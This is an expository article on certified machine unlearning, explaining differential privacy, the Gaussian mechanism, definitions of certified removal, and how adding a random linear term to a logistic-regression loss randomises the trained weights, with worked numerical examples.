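# Certified unlearning with a random linear term in the training loss

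## Background: regularised training, deletion requests and differential privacy

Certified unlearning removes a data point's influence from a trained machine learning model using less computation than retraining, with a proven bound on the influence that remains. One way to get such a bound is to add a random linear term to the training loss. This makes the trained model random, and the randomness masks the small influence that remains after deletion. The bound takes its form from differential privacy, a theory of how much a published result can reveal about any one person in the underlying data.

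### Why data has to come out of a model

Much of the pressure to delete data comes from privacy law. Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR, entitles people to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" on grounds such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing. There are exceptions, for instance for freedom of expression and legal claims. In February 2026 the EDPB, the board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities, described the right to erasure as one of the most frequently exercised rights in the GDPR.

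The right to deletion applies less clearly to a model than to the database behind it. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB says that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous depends on how likely anyone is to get personal data out of it. If the training was unlawful, an authority may order the owner to erase the offending part of the dataset or, where that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model itself. When deciding whether erasing the whole dataset or the model is proportionate, the authority may consider whether retraining would fix the problem. Similarly, California amended its privacy act to provide that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, as Francis, Do and Gray explain in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*.

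The French authority's guidance, CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), is more practical. It ranks retraining as the most effective answer to an erasure request and lets owners collect requests for a periodic retraining, within a one-month deadline that they can extend by two months. It also accepts that retraining may cost too much. For example, the owner of a large language model may in principle refuse a public figure's request to be erased from it. But CNIL warns that owners may later have to grant requests they can now refuse if unlearning techniques improve. A cheap and reliable deletion method would therefore change both what the law can require and how much compliance costs.

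*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) lists several reasons to delete data as well as privacy. The data may be poisoned (planted to corrupt the model), copyrighted, or collected by an owner who had no right to it. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) gives much the same list. Both papers treat retraining on the remaining data as the gold standard, but one that often takes too much compute or is impossible.

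Retraining time depends on the model. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) compared retraining with a faster update. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, training took 15.6 seconds and a deletion took 0.04 seconds. For a neural network that reads house numbers in photographs, training took 1.5 hours and a deletion took 0.27 seconds, though the update changed only a linear model on top of the network. Fifteen seconds is short enough that an owner with a small model and few deletion requests should simply retrain. Faster methods are useful for larger models and steady streams of requests.

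### The regularised training loss

Take n training points, each a vector x_i of d numbers with a label y_i that is either +1 or −1. A linear classifier has a weight vector w, also of d numbers, and predicts the label from the sign of wᵀx. Training means choosing the w that minimises the regularised training loss, which Guo and colleagues write as

L(w; D) = Σ ℓ(wᵀx_i, y_i) + (λn/2)‖w‖².

The sum adds up the model's errors on the training points. The second term is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. (The pseudo-code in the same paper omits the factor ½, so a given λ there corresponds to 2λ in this formula.)

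In logistic regression the error on one point is ℓ = ln(1 + exp(−y wᵀx)). Write s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) for the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model then gives the correct label a probability of s(y wᵀx), and ℓ is minus the logarithm of that probability: close to zero for a confident correct answer, large for a confident wrong one. Two derivatives of the loss do most of the work in what follows. The gradient, the vector of first derivatives, is

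∇L(w; D) = −Σ (1 − s_i) y_i x_i + λn w,

where s_i is short for s(y_i wᵀx_i). The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves, is

∇²L(w; D) = Σ s_i(1 − s_i) x_i x_iᵀ + λn I,

where I is the identity matrix. If the owner scales the data so that every ‖x_i‖ is at most 1, no single point can contribute a vector longer than 1 to the gradient, since 1 − s_i lies between 0 and 1. Nor can it add more than ¼ to the curvature in any direction, because s(1 − s) is largest at s = ½.

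The penalty alone gives the loss a curvature of λn in every direction, and the data can only add to it. This makes L strongly convex. In the definition that Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, use, a function L is μ-strongly convex if, for any two weight vectors f and g and any α between 0 and 1,

L(αf + (1 − α)g) ≤ αL(f) + (1 − α)L(g) − ½μα(1 − α)‖f − g‖².

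Here μ = λn. The last term makes the function lie below the straight line between any two of its points by a definite amount, so the loss has exactly one minimiser. A minimum exists because the penalty grows without limit as ‖w‖ does. Suppose two different vectors f and g both attained the lowest value m. Then setting α = ½ shows that their midpoint would have a loss of at most m − (λn/8)‖f − g‖², which contradicts m being the lowest value. The minimiser w* is therefore unique, and it is the only point where the gradient is zero.

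Strong convexity also limits how far w* can move when a point is deleted from the data. Let D′ be the data without that point, with the penalty reduced to λ(n − 1)/2 to match, and let w′ be its minimiser. At w′ the other terms cancel, so the gradient of the original loss is the deleted point's own gradient, which has length at most 1, plus λw′. The length of λw′ is also at most 1, because λ(n − 1)w′ equals minus the sum of the n − 1 remaining gradients, each of length at most 1. The gradient at w′ therefore has length at most 2, and since the loss has curvature of at least λn, w′ is within 2/(λn) of w*. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove the same bound for replacing one point with another. The bound on any one person's influence on the model is thus inversely proportional to the size of the dataset.

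### Differential privacy

Training as described so far is deterministic, so an observer who knows every other point can compute both w* and w′ and check which one the owner has published. This check works whenever the two vectors differ, however slightly. Hiding the difference requires randomness, and differential privacy measures how well a given amount of randomness hides it.

A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one point, and every set E of possible outputs,

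P[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

D and D′ are interchangeable, so the inequality holds in both directions. Definitions of "differ in one point" vary. Heinzler and colleagues let one dataset contain an extra point, which suits deletion, while Chaudhuri and colleagues swap one point for another. A swap is a removal followed by an addition, so values of ε under the two conventions can differ by a factor of about two.

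On its own ε means little to most readers, but it has an exact translation into the errors of a statistical test. Imagine an observer who sees the published model and must decide whether a certain person's data went into it. The observer can raise a false alarm or can miss a point that was there. *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) sets out the equivalence: an algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when every such test satisfies

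detection rate ≤ e^ε · (false alarm rate) + δ,

together with the matching inequality for the reversed test. *Setting $\varepsilon$ is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) puts the same constraint as a trade-off, in which pushing one error rate down must at some point push the other up.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, an observer who accepts a 5% false alarm rate can detect the point at most about 13.6% of the time (2.718 × 0.05 + 0.0001). Guessing at random with the same false alarm rate, without using the model, would detect it 5% of the time. The model therefore helps the observer only a little, and the limit holds even if the observer has unlimited computing power and knows all the other points. The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 3 and the same false alarm rate, the two inequalities together allow a detection rate of 95%.

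The parameter δ allows for rare failures, and it should be smaller when n is larger. An algorithm that published each record with probability δ would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. With δ = 0.0001 and a million records, it would expose about a hundred people. Gaussian noise does not fail in this all-or-nothing way, but the example suggests that 0.0001 is a loose setting for a large dataset.

### Sensitivity and the Gaussian mechanism

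The amount of noise a computation needs depends on its sensitivity, the largest change Δ that adding or removing one data point can make to the result. If the result is a vector, Δ is the length of the largest possible change. By the argument above, the minimiser of the regularised loss has a sensitivity of at most 2/(λn).

The Gaussian mechanism computes the vector and adds an independent Gaussian random number to each coordinate, with mean zero and standard deviation

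σ = (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

For ε up to 1, the result is (ε, δ)-differentially private. Two neighbouring datasets give two Gaussian distributions of the same width, whose centres are at most Δ apart. The privacy loss of a published output is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability density under the first dataset and under the second. It measures how strongly the output is evidence for one dataset over the other. When the centres are Δ apart, the privacy loss is Gaussian, with mean Δ²/(2σ²) and variance Δ²/σ². The formula makes σ large enough that the privacy loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ, which is sufficient for differential privacy.

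With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the formula gives σ = 4.34Δ. The privacy loss has a mean of about 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.23, so it is typically far below the bound of 1.

The restriction on ε matters, and people have often overlooked it. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, show that for large ε the noise must shrink no faster than 1/√ε, whereas the formula shrinks it like 1/ε and so eventually adds too little. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) names a string of published papers that applied the formula at settings where the promised guarantee does not hold. Balle and Wang replace it with an exact condition. Writing Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if

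Φ(Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ.

A computer can quickly solve this for σ. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the answer is about 3.2Δ, so the classical formula is safe at this setting but adds roughly a third more noise than necessary. Proofs still usually use the classical formula because it gives σ explicitly.

### The running example

All later calculations use logistic regression with every ‖x‖ at most 1, λ = 0.01, d = 784 weights, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. The dataset has either n = 10,001 or n = 1,000,001 points, so that a round number remains after one deletion. The values are similar to those in experiments by Guo and colleagues, who trained a classifier to tell handwritten threes from eights in MNIST, whose images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and who set δ to 0.0001 throughout. The example is also typical of unlearning theory, which mostly concerns convex losses and models with few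 weights relative to the data, according to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems.

| Quantity | n = 10,001 | n = 1,000,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum curvature of the loss, λn | 100 | 10,000 |
| Bound on the sensitivity of the minimiser, 2/(λn) | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| σ if the Gaussian mechanism protects the weights | 0.087 | 0.00087 |
| Typical length of that noise over 784 weights | 2.4 | 0.024 |

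For comparison, the minimiser w* has length at most 11.8, because its loss is no higher than the loss at w = 0, which is n ln 2, and so (λ/2)‖w*‖² is at most ln 2. With ten thousand points, the noise is a sizeable fraction of the longest weight vector that training could produce, but with a million it is negligible. In both cases the noise is about 120 times as long as the largest shift it has to hide. The direction in which a deletion will move the weights is not known in advance, so the mechanism has to spread noise over all 784 of them.

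## What certified removal promises

Someone who asks for their data to be deleted wants a model that could just as well have been trained without it. Certified removal states this as a mathematical condition. It is narrower than differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about every point in its training data. Two definitions of certified removal are in use, and whether the model's owner has to add noise during training depends on which one is used.

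### Comparison with a retrained model

Let A be the training algorithm, D the dataset, x the point to delete, and R the retained data, which is D without x. A removal mechanism M takes the trained model A(D), the dataset and the point, and returns an updated model. Guo and colleagues say that M performs (ε, δ)-certified removal for A if, for every dataset D, every point x in it and every set E of possible models,

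P[M(A(D), D, x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[A(R) ∈ E] + δ, and

P[A(R) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(A(D), D, x) ∈ E] + δ.

The inequalities have the same form as those of differential privacy, but here the observer uses a statistical test to distinguish an updated model from a retrained one.

The idea comes from *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019). The paper's main definition requires the updated model to have exactly the same distribution as a retrained one. An appendix relaxes this to a single inequality, which limits how much likelier any outcome can be after an update than after retraining. Retraining could then still produce some models that the update never produces, and an observer who saw one of those would know that the owner had retrained from scratch. The second inequality above prevents this.

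Retraining meets the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0, so certified removal is possible for any training algorithm. The difficulty is achieving it with less computation than retraining.

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points out that "forgetting" under this definition covers only what the model knows because it trained on the deleted point. If a retrained model would classify that point correctly, the updated model should too. An owner who deletes one image of a handwritten three should expect the model to still classify that image as a three, because thousands of similar images remain in the training data.

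### Why nearly the right weights can give a point away

Guo and colleagues use a small regression problem to show that a simpler promise, that the updated weights lie close to the retrained ones, is too weak. The training inputs are the basis vectors e_1, …, e_d, where e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and the label of e_i is the number i. Each weight then depends on only one data point. Training gives the weight a non-zero value if that point is in the data, but the penalty on large weights makes it exactly zero if the point is absent.

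With squared error, d = n = 784 and λ = 0.01, the fifth weight minimises (w_5 − 5)² + 3.92 w_5², which gives w_5 ≈ 1.02. Suppose the owner deletes the fifth point with an approximate update that brings w_5 down to 0.000001. Retraining would give w_5 = 0, so the updated weights are very close to the retrained ones by any ordinary measure of distance, but anyone who reads them can see that w_5 is not zero and so that the fifth point was once in the data. Let E be the set of models with w_5 ≠ 0. The updated model is in E with probability 1 and the retrained model with probability 0, so the definition's first inequality holds only if δ = 1.

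Something similar can happen in a text classifier with one weight per word if a rare surname occurs in only one person's messages. Even a tiny weight on that surname would show that the classifier had been trained on those messages.

Adding noise solves the problem if the retrained model has it too. With independent Gaussian noise on every weight of both models, w_5 is non-zero in each, and an observer has to distinguish two normal distributions whose means differ by 0.000001. A standard deviation of 0.0000043 is enough to hide that difference at ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, by the formula for the Gaussian mechanism and assuming the other weights match exactly. The noise only has to be a few times larger than the error left by the update, however large the deleted point's original influence was, so a more accurate update needs less noise.

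### Why the training algorithm has to be random

In the definition of Guo and colleagues the owner cannot leave training alone and add noise only when a deletion request arrives. Suppose A is deterministic, so that retraining on R always gives the same weight vector w′. Take E to be the set of all models except w′. The retrained model is never in E, so the first inequality becomes

P[M(A(D), D, x) ≠ w′] ≤ δ.

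With δ = 0.0001, the update must reproduce the retrained weights exactly in at least 9,999 out of 10,000 cases. Adding Gaussian noise to the updated weights reduces the probability that they equal w′ to zero. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion using a game in which an adversary reruns the deterministic training and wins if the result differs from the model it was given.

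Some models allow exact updates. In *Remember What You Want to Forget*, Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) give the example of a model that is the average a of n numbers. To delete the number z, the owner computes (na − z)/(n − 1), which is exactly the average of the remaining numbers, so ε and δ are both zero without added noise. Logistic regression has no such exact formula, so an update that takes less compute than retraining leaves an error. Hiding that error requires the retrained model to be random. The random linear term bᵀw supplies this randomness during training.

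### Comparison of the deletion procedure with itself

Sekhari and colleagues avoid the need for random training by changing the model used for comparison. Their deletion procedure M receives the point to delete, the trained model and some stored statistics T(D), which might be an average or a matrix of second derivatives. For a single deletion, they require that for every set E of possible models

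P[M(x, A(D), T(D)) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(∅, A(R), T(R)) ∈ E] + δ,

together with the reversed inequality. The symbol ∅ stands for an empty request. On the right-hand side the owner trains on data that never held x and then runs the deletion procedure anyway, with nothing to delete. Since M runs on both sides, it can add the noise on both sides, and A can remain deterministic.

This definition includes the comparison with retraining as a special case. If M returns the model unchanged whenever the request is empty, the right-hand side is simply A(R), and the condition becomes the one that Guo's group uses. (Their mechanism also sees the whole dataset, whereas Sekhari and colleagues want statistics whose size does not grow with n, so that the owner need not keep the data.)

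In practice, random training makes every model somewhat less accurate, even if nobody ever asks for a deletion, whereas the original model keeps its full accuracy if only the deletion procedure adds noise. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) adopt the self-comparison in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* because they want to cover deterministic training, which avoids this loss. They list three papers from 2025 that do the same.

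The self-comparison gives a slightly weaker promise. If training is deterministic, an observer who knows all of R can compute A(R), see that the published weights differ from it by a small random amount, and conclude that the owner has run the deletion procedure. The guarantee still hides which point the owner deleted and whether the request was empty. But if the owner only runs the procedure for real requests, the noise is evidence that someone's data used to be there. The owner could prevent this by running the procedure on a fixed schedule, using empty requests when there is nothing to delete. Random training avoids the problem because a model after deletion looks like any freshly trained model.

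Neither definition requires the model to be accurate. A procedure that replaces every model with the same untrained one removes all trace of the deleted point. It satisfies the self-comparison with ε = 0, because both sides are identical. It fails the comparison with retraining, and *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) counts the exclusion of such procedures as a flaw of definitions based on retraining. The flaw seems minor, since an owner who wants a useful model will want one that resembles a retrained model anyway. Some later papers loosen the comparison. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) requires only that some algorithm without access to the deleted data produces similar outputs, and *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) refers to "a suitable retraining procedure".

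### Differential privacy implies removal

If the training algorithm is differentially private, the owner can answer a deletion request by doing nothing. The proof takes three lines. Let M return the trained model unchanged, so that M(A(D), D, x) = A(D). The datasets D and R differ in one point, so differential privacy gives

P[A(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[A(R) ∈ E] + δ

and the same inequality with D and R exchanged. These are the two conditions for certified removal, with the same ε and δ.

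The argument fails for the swap version of differential privacy, which compares only datasets of equal size. An algorithm that published only the number of training points would satisfy that version with ε = 0, but if its output were left unchanged after a deletion, the count would be one too high. Ginart and colleagues warn that differential privacy need not hide the size of the dataset, whereas a deletion should not leak it.

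Doing nothing also requires more noise as the number of deletions grows. If one point can move the weights by Δ, ten points can move them by up to 10Δ, and the Gaussian mechanism then needs ten times the noise. Before training, the owner has to choose how many deletions to allow for, without knowing how many people will ask.

### Removal does not imply differential privacy

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training data and gives each new input the label of the closest stored point. To delete a point, the owner erases its record. This leaves exactly the model that training on R would have produced, so it is certified removal with ε = 0 and δ = 0. Guo and colleagues note that the deletion takes constant time. But the classifier is not differentially private in any useful sense. Let E be the set of models that contain the record x. The model trained on D is in E with probability 1,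 and the model trained on R is in E with probability 0, so the inequality again requires δ = 1.

The gap also appears for ordinary models with d weights, not only when the "model" is a copy of the data, as in the example. Sekhari and colleagues ask how many points an owner can delete while keeping the expected error on new data within 0.01 of the best possible. For convex losses, a procedure that uses the deleted points can delete on the order of n/d^(1/4) points. Standard differentially private training, which ignores the requests, manages about n/d^(1/2), and they cite a proof that for some problems no method that ignores the requests can avoid the factor d^(1/2). With the 784 weights of the running example, the ratio between the two is about 5, ignoring constants and the dependence on ε and δ.

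Certified removal is easier to achieve than differential privacy because it involves fewer comparisons. For a fixed retained dataset R, deleting any point x from a model trained on R ∪ {x} must give about the same result as training on R. Models trained on different retained datasets can differ by any amount. Differential privacy requires similar outputs for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including pairs made up entirely of points that nobody wants to delete. Heinzler and colleagues write that an owner must hide what has been removed, "but not what remains". The owner can therefore fit the noise to the retained data, or even to a single request.

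Two different deleted points are still hard to tell apart, since both updated models must resemble the same A(R). Write p for the probability that the model after deleting x falls in E, q for the probability under retraining, and p′ for the probability after deleting x′ instead. Then p ≤ e^ε q + δ and q ≤ e^ε p′ + δ, and combining them gives

p ≤ e^(2ε) p′ + (1 + e^ε)δ.

An observer who knows R and sees only the updated model may try to work out which of two points the owner deleted. If removal is certified with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the guarantee against this observer has ε = 2 and δ ≈ 0.0004.

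### What stays exposed

Certified removal does not keep the retained points private. A nearest-neighbour classifier meets the definition perfectly, yet it exposes every remaining record in full. Protecting people's data while it is still in use also requires differential privacy, at whatever ε is practical for the owner.

The guarantee also assumes that an observer sees the model only after deletion. Someone who kept the earlier model can sometimes recover the deleted data even after exact removal. For example, given the average a of n numbers and the average a′ of the n − 1 that remain, anyone can compute the deleted number as na − (n − 1)a′. Chourasia and Shah exclude such attacks from their analysis because they argue that the right to be forgotten does not cover information published before the request.

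They do show that exposure of the retained points can harm the deleted ones. In their example, the "model" is the sum of its data. The dataset is either {−2, −1, 2}, with sum −1, or {−2, 1, 2}, with sum 1. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion; otherwise, everyone with a positive number does. The sum after deletion is 2 in the first case and −2 in the second. Even though the owner has retrained perfectly, an observer who knows how people react and sees only the final sum can tell whether the deleted data included −1 or 1, because the original sum determined who stayed.

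The definition of certified removal does not prevent this, because it treats the deleted point as fixed in advance, whereas here the requests depend on the published model. Chourasia and Shah prove that when requests can depend on published models, a deletion method must also protect the privacy of the retained points. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) found that such requests broke the guarantees of existing deletion methods in practice. In its experiments, adding a little noise was enough to defeat the particular request sequences that had caused the failures, though this was too little noise for the paper's theorems to apply.

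## How a random linear term makes the trained weights random

To make training random, the owner draws a noise vector b of d random numbers once, before training starts, and then minimises

L_b(w; D) = Σ ℓ(wᵀx_i, y_i) + (λn/2)‖w‖² + bᵀw.

The first two terms are the regularised training loss L. The third term adds the same slope at every w, which moves the minimum to a point that depends on b. The owner can still use any optimiser that works for L.

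### Names for the places where noise can go

Chaudhuri and colleagues named this method objective perturbation, after the objective, the function that training minimises. Guo and colleagues mostly call it loss perturbation. Cortild and Cartis (2026), in *Quadratic Objective Perturbation*, call it linear objective perturbation to distinguish it from their own method, which adds a random quadratic term.

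Output perturbation is a different method, in which the owner trains without noise and then adds noise to the finished weights. The two are easy to confuse because the linear term also randomises the weights, and Guo and colleagues at one point describe their method as a random perturbation of the model parameters at training time. In output perturbation the owner directly chooses the distribution of the noise on the weights, whereas with a linear term the owner chooses the distribution of b, and the data determine how far each b moves the weights.

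Gradient perturbation adds fresh noise at every step of training. A linear term adds the same vector b at every step of gradient descent, since the gradient of L_b is ∇L(w; D) + b. Redberg, Koskela and Wang (2023) point out this contrast in *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation*.

### One noise vector for each weight vector

At the minimum of L_b the gradient is zero, so ∇L(w; D) + b = 0, or

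b = −∇L(w; D).

For logistic regression this is b = Σ (1 − s_i) y_i x_i − λn w. For a fixed dataset, the equation pairs each noise vector b with exactly one weight vector w, and vice versa. Each b gives only one w because adding a linear term doesn't change the curvature of the loss, so L_b is as strongly convex as L and has a single minimiser. Each w comes from only one b because the right-hand side of the equation determines b from w.

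If b can take any value, training on any dataset can therefore produce any weight vector. An observer who sees the published weights can only judge which dataset makes them more likely, whereas deterministic training would let the observer rule out a dataset. This protection depends on keeping b secret, because someone who knew both b and w could check directly which dataset satisfies the equation.

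Completing the square gives another way to picture the linear term. The penalty and the linear term together equal

(λn/2)‖w + b/(λn)‖²

minus a constant that does not depend on w. The ordinary penalty pulls the weights towards zero, whereas this one pulls them towards the random point −b/(λn). Take the running example with 784 weights and a Gaussian b with σ = 1, so that b has a typical length of 28. The random point is then about 0.28 from zero if n = 10,001, and 0.0028 from zero if n = 1,000,001. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that the minimiser never moves farther than this distance, ‖b‖/(λn).

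### The density of the trained weights

Let p be the probability density of b. The probability that the trained weights fall in a small region around w is the probability that b falls in the matching region around −∇L(w; D). If w changes by a small vector v, the matching noise vector changes by −∇²L(w; D)v. The region of noise vectors therefore has |det ∇²L(w; D)| times the volume of the region of weights, and the density of the weights is

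f(w; D) = p(−∇L(w; D)) · |det ∇²L(w; D)|.

This is the standard change of variables for probability densities. The first factor measures how likely the required noise vector is. The second factor, the determinant, accounts for the change in volume. It is large where the loss is steeply curved, because many different noise vectors lead to nearly the same weights there. The determinant is the product of the curvatures in d perpendicular directions. Each curvature is at least λn, so the determinant is never zero.

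The formula requires a loss with second derivatives, but it still works if they are missing at a few points. Chaudhuri and colleagues consider a loss for the support vector machine, another linear classifier, and this loss has no second derivative at a few values of wᵀx. The weight vectors that produce these values form a finite number of flat sheets in the space of weights, and the trained weights lie on one of these sheets with probability zero.

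The formula also assumes that training reaches the exact minimum, but a real optimiser stops slightly short of it. Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, study the weights after N steps of gradient descent on a loss with a random linear term. They prove that, under a certain condition, the map from b to these weights is still smooth and invertible on the range of values that their privacy proof needs. The same change of variables then works, and the correction to the privacy bound shrinks geometrically as N grows.

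### Flat directions receive more noise

The density does not show directly how far a given b moves the weights. To find this, compare the minimiser w of L_b with the minimiser w* of L. The gradient of L is −b at w and zero at w*. The difference between the two gradients equals H̄(w − w*), where H̄ is the average Hessian along the straight line between the two points. Therefore

w − w* = −H̄⁻¹b.

Redberg and colleagues derive this equation using the Hessian at a single point on the line. Such a point may not exist when the gradient has several coordinates, but the Hessian averaged along the line always satisfies the equation and obeys the same bounds. If the noise is small, the Hessian hardly changes along the line, so the weights move by about −H⁻¹b, where H is the Hessian at w*.

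Gaussian noise with scale σ therefore gives the weights a standard deviation of about σ/h in a direction where the loss has curvature h. In the running example with n = 10,001, the penalty contributes a curvature of 100 in every direction, and the data can add up to 2,500 in any one direction, so the flattest direction can receive up to 26 times as much noise as the steepest. Steep directions are rare because the data's contributions over all 784 perpendicular directions add up to at most 2,500. At most 25 directions can have a curvature above 200, and at most 250 above 110. In the other 534 or more, the penalty almost entirely determines how much noise the weights receive.

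Removing a data point also moves the minimiser by roughly the inverse Hessian times a vector of limited length, so the noise is largest in the directions where a deletion can move the weights farthest.

Without a penalty, a direction with no curvature from the data would receive unlimited noise. *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime* (Dwork, Tankala and Zhang, 2024) calculates this effect for linear regression with squared error when the numbers of data points and weights are both large. As the penalty shrinks to zero, any fixed amount of noise makes the error in the estimated weights grow without limit if there are fewer points than weights, but adds only a finite amount to the error if there are more.

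### What one data point changes

Let D′ be the data without the point (x, y), and fix a weight vector w. Training on D gives w if the noise vector is b = −∇L(w; D), and training on D′ gives the same w if the noise vector is b′ = −∇L(w; D′). The difference between the two noise vectors is

b′ − b = ∇ℓ(wᵀx, y) + λw.

The first term is the deleted point's gradient. The second is its share of the penalty, which appears because the penalty's strength falls from λn to λ(n − 1). An observer who sees w must decide whether b or b′ was the noise vector. If the two are close compared with the spread of the noise, p has similar values at both, and the observer can learn little from the weights about which dataset the owner used. The linear term's differential privacy guarantee depends on this comparison.

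In logistic regression on scaled data, the point's gradient still has length at most 1. With the noise, the bound on the length of λw rises from 1 to 1 + ‖b‖/n, because λn w now equals a sum of n vectors of length at most 1, minus b. The total shift is therefore at most 2 + ‖b‖/n, which is about 2.003 in the smaller running example with σ = 1.

Other conventions give slightly different bounds. Redberg and colleagues keep the penalty fixed when a point leaves, so the term λw disappears and the bound is 1. Chaudhuri and colleagues also keep the penalty fixed but swap one point for another, so the shift is the difference between two gradients and has length at most 2.

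The deleted point also affects the volume factor, because the Hessian loses the term s(1 − s)xxᵀ, where s is short for s(y wᵀx). With a fixed penalty, this multiplies the determinant by

1 − s(1 − s) xᵀH⁻¹x,

where H is now the Hessian of L at w, with the point included. If the penalty contributes a curvature of 100, this factor is at least 0.9975. *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy* (2021) uses the ratio of the two densities to calculate how much a particular published model reveals about a particular person, instead of taking the worst case over all models and people.

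All of this requires a limit on the length of each data point's gradient. With squared error the gradient is 2(wᵀx − y)x, which grows without limit as the prediction gets worse, so no fixed noise scale is large enough for every w. Cortild and Cartis see this as the main weakness of the linear term, which shifts the minimiser but doesn't change the curvature. Their random quadratic term does both. It requires the gradients of different data points to be within a bounded distance of each other at only one reference value of w, though it also needs a limit on how fast each gradient changes. Logistic regression on scaled data doesn't need the quadratic term because its gradients are already bounded.

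### When the loss is linear

Redberg and colleagues give a case in which the effect of the noise is especially simple. Let the loss on a point be xᵀw, let the penalty be (k/2)‖w‖² with a fixed strength k, and let the dataset contain a single point x. The owner then minimises

(x + b)ᵀw + (k/2)‖w‖²,

and setting the gradient to zero gives w = −(x + b)/k. Without the point, the result is −b/k.

If b is Gaussian, both results are Gaussian with standard deviation σ/k in each coordinate, and their centres are ‖x‖/k apart. This is the Gaussian mechanism applied to −x/k. The penalty's strength doesn't affect privacy here, because the distance between the centres and the standard deviation of the noise are both proportional to 1/k. With more data points, the result is −(Σx_i + b)/k, a rescaled sum of the data with Gaussian noise added.

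In this case, adding noise to the loss is equivalent to adding noise to the weights because the Hessian is kI for every w and every dataset. The volume factor is therefore constant, and removing the point shifts the required noise by x for every w. In logistic regression, both the volume factor and the shift depend on w, which depends on b.

Redberg and colleagues use the example to show how strong a general guarantee can be. A theorem that covers every loss whose gradients have length at most 1 also covers this one, so its guarantee cannot be stronger than that of the Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity 1. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the exact condition of Balle and Wang then requires σ to be at least about 3.2.

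### A logistic example with one weight

Take 100 people who all have x = 1, of whom 70 have the label +1 and 30 have the label −1. With λ = 0.01, the penalty is w²/2. The gradient of the loss is 100 s(w) − 70 + w, and the curvature is 100 s(w)(1 − s(w)) + 1. The noise vector is a single number b, and the trained weight solves

100 s(w) + w = 70 − b.

The table gives the solution for five values of b. The last column assumes Gaussian noise with σ = 5.

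| b | Trained weight w | Approximation w* − b/H | Curvature at w | Density at w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 1.993 | 1.705 | 11.6 | 0.0003 |
| −5 | 1.044 | 1.033 | 20.3 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.809 | 0.809 | 22.3 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 0.593 | 0.585 | 23.9 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 0 | −0.087 | 26.0 | 0.0007 |

The approximation is accurate to about 0.01 when b is one standard deviation from zero, but it is off by almost 0.3 at b = −20. The values 5 and −5 are equally likely for b, yet the volume factor gives the trained weight a higher density at 0.593 than at 1.044. The loss curves more sharply at 0.593, so a given range of b produces a narrower range of weights there.

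Removing one person with the label −1 would raise the trained weight from 0.809 to 0.841 if there were no noise. The noise gives the trained weight a standard deviation of about 0.22, seven times the size of this shift.

An observer who sees the weight 0.809 knows that it came from b = 0 if the person was in the data and from b′ = 0.70 otherwise. The difference of 0.70 is the sum of the person's gradient, 0.692, and their share of the penalty, 0.008. The Gaussian density is 1% higher at 0 than at 0.70, and the curvature is 1% higher with the person in the data. The weight 0.809 is therefore about 2% more likely if the person was in the data, so seeing it is very weak evidence that they were.

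Some outputs reveal more. For example, a weight of 0 requires b = 20 with the person and b′ = 20.5 without. The shift is now only 0.5, but the Gaussian density falls so steeply this far from its centre that the weight is 51% more likely with the person in the data. Noise of 20 or more has a probability of only about 3 in 100,000. Larger values of b would reveal even more, so Gaussian noise needs a positive δ to allow for these rare outputs.

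### Two noise distributions

Chaudhuri and colleagues draw b from a density proportional to exp(−a‖b‖), where increasing a reduces the noise. If b shifts by a vector of length t, this density changes by a factor of at most e^(at), wherever b lies. The same limit therefore applies to every output, so the guarantee can have δ = 0.

To sample from this distribution, the owner picks a direction uniformly at random and then draws a length from the gamma distribution with shape d and scale 1/a. The length follows a gamma distribution because a sphere of radius r in d dimensions has a surface area proportional to r^(d−1), which makes the density of the length proportional to r^(d−1)e^(−ar). This is also the distribution of a sum of d independent exponential variables, each with mean 1/a, so the length has mean d/a and standard deviation √d/a. With many weights, the standard deviation is small relative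 to the mean, and the length is nearly always close to d/a.

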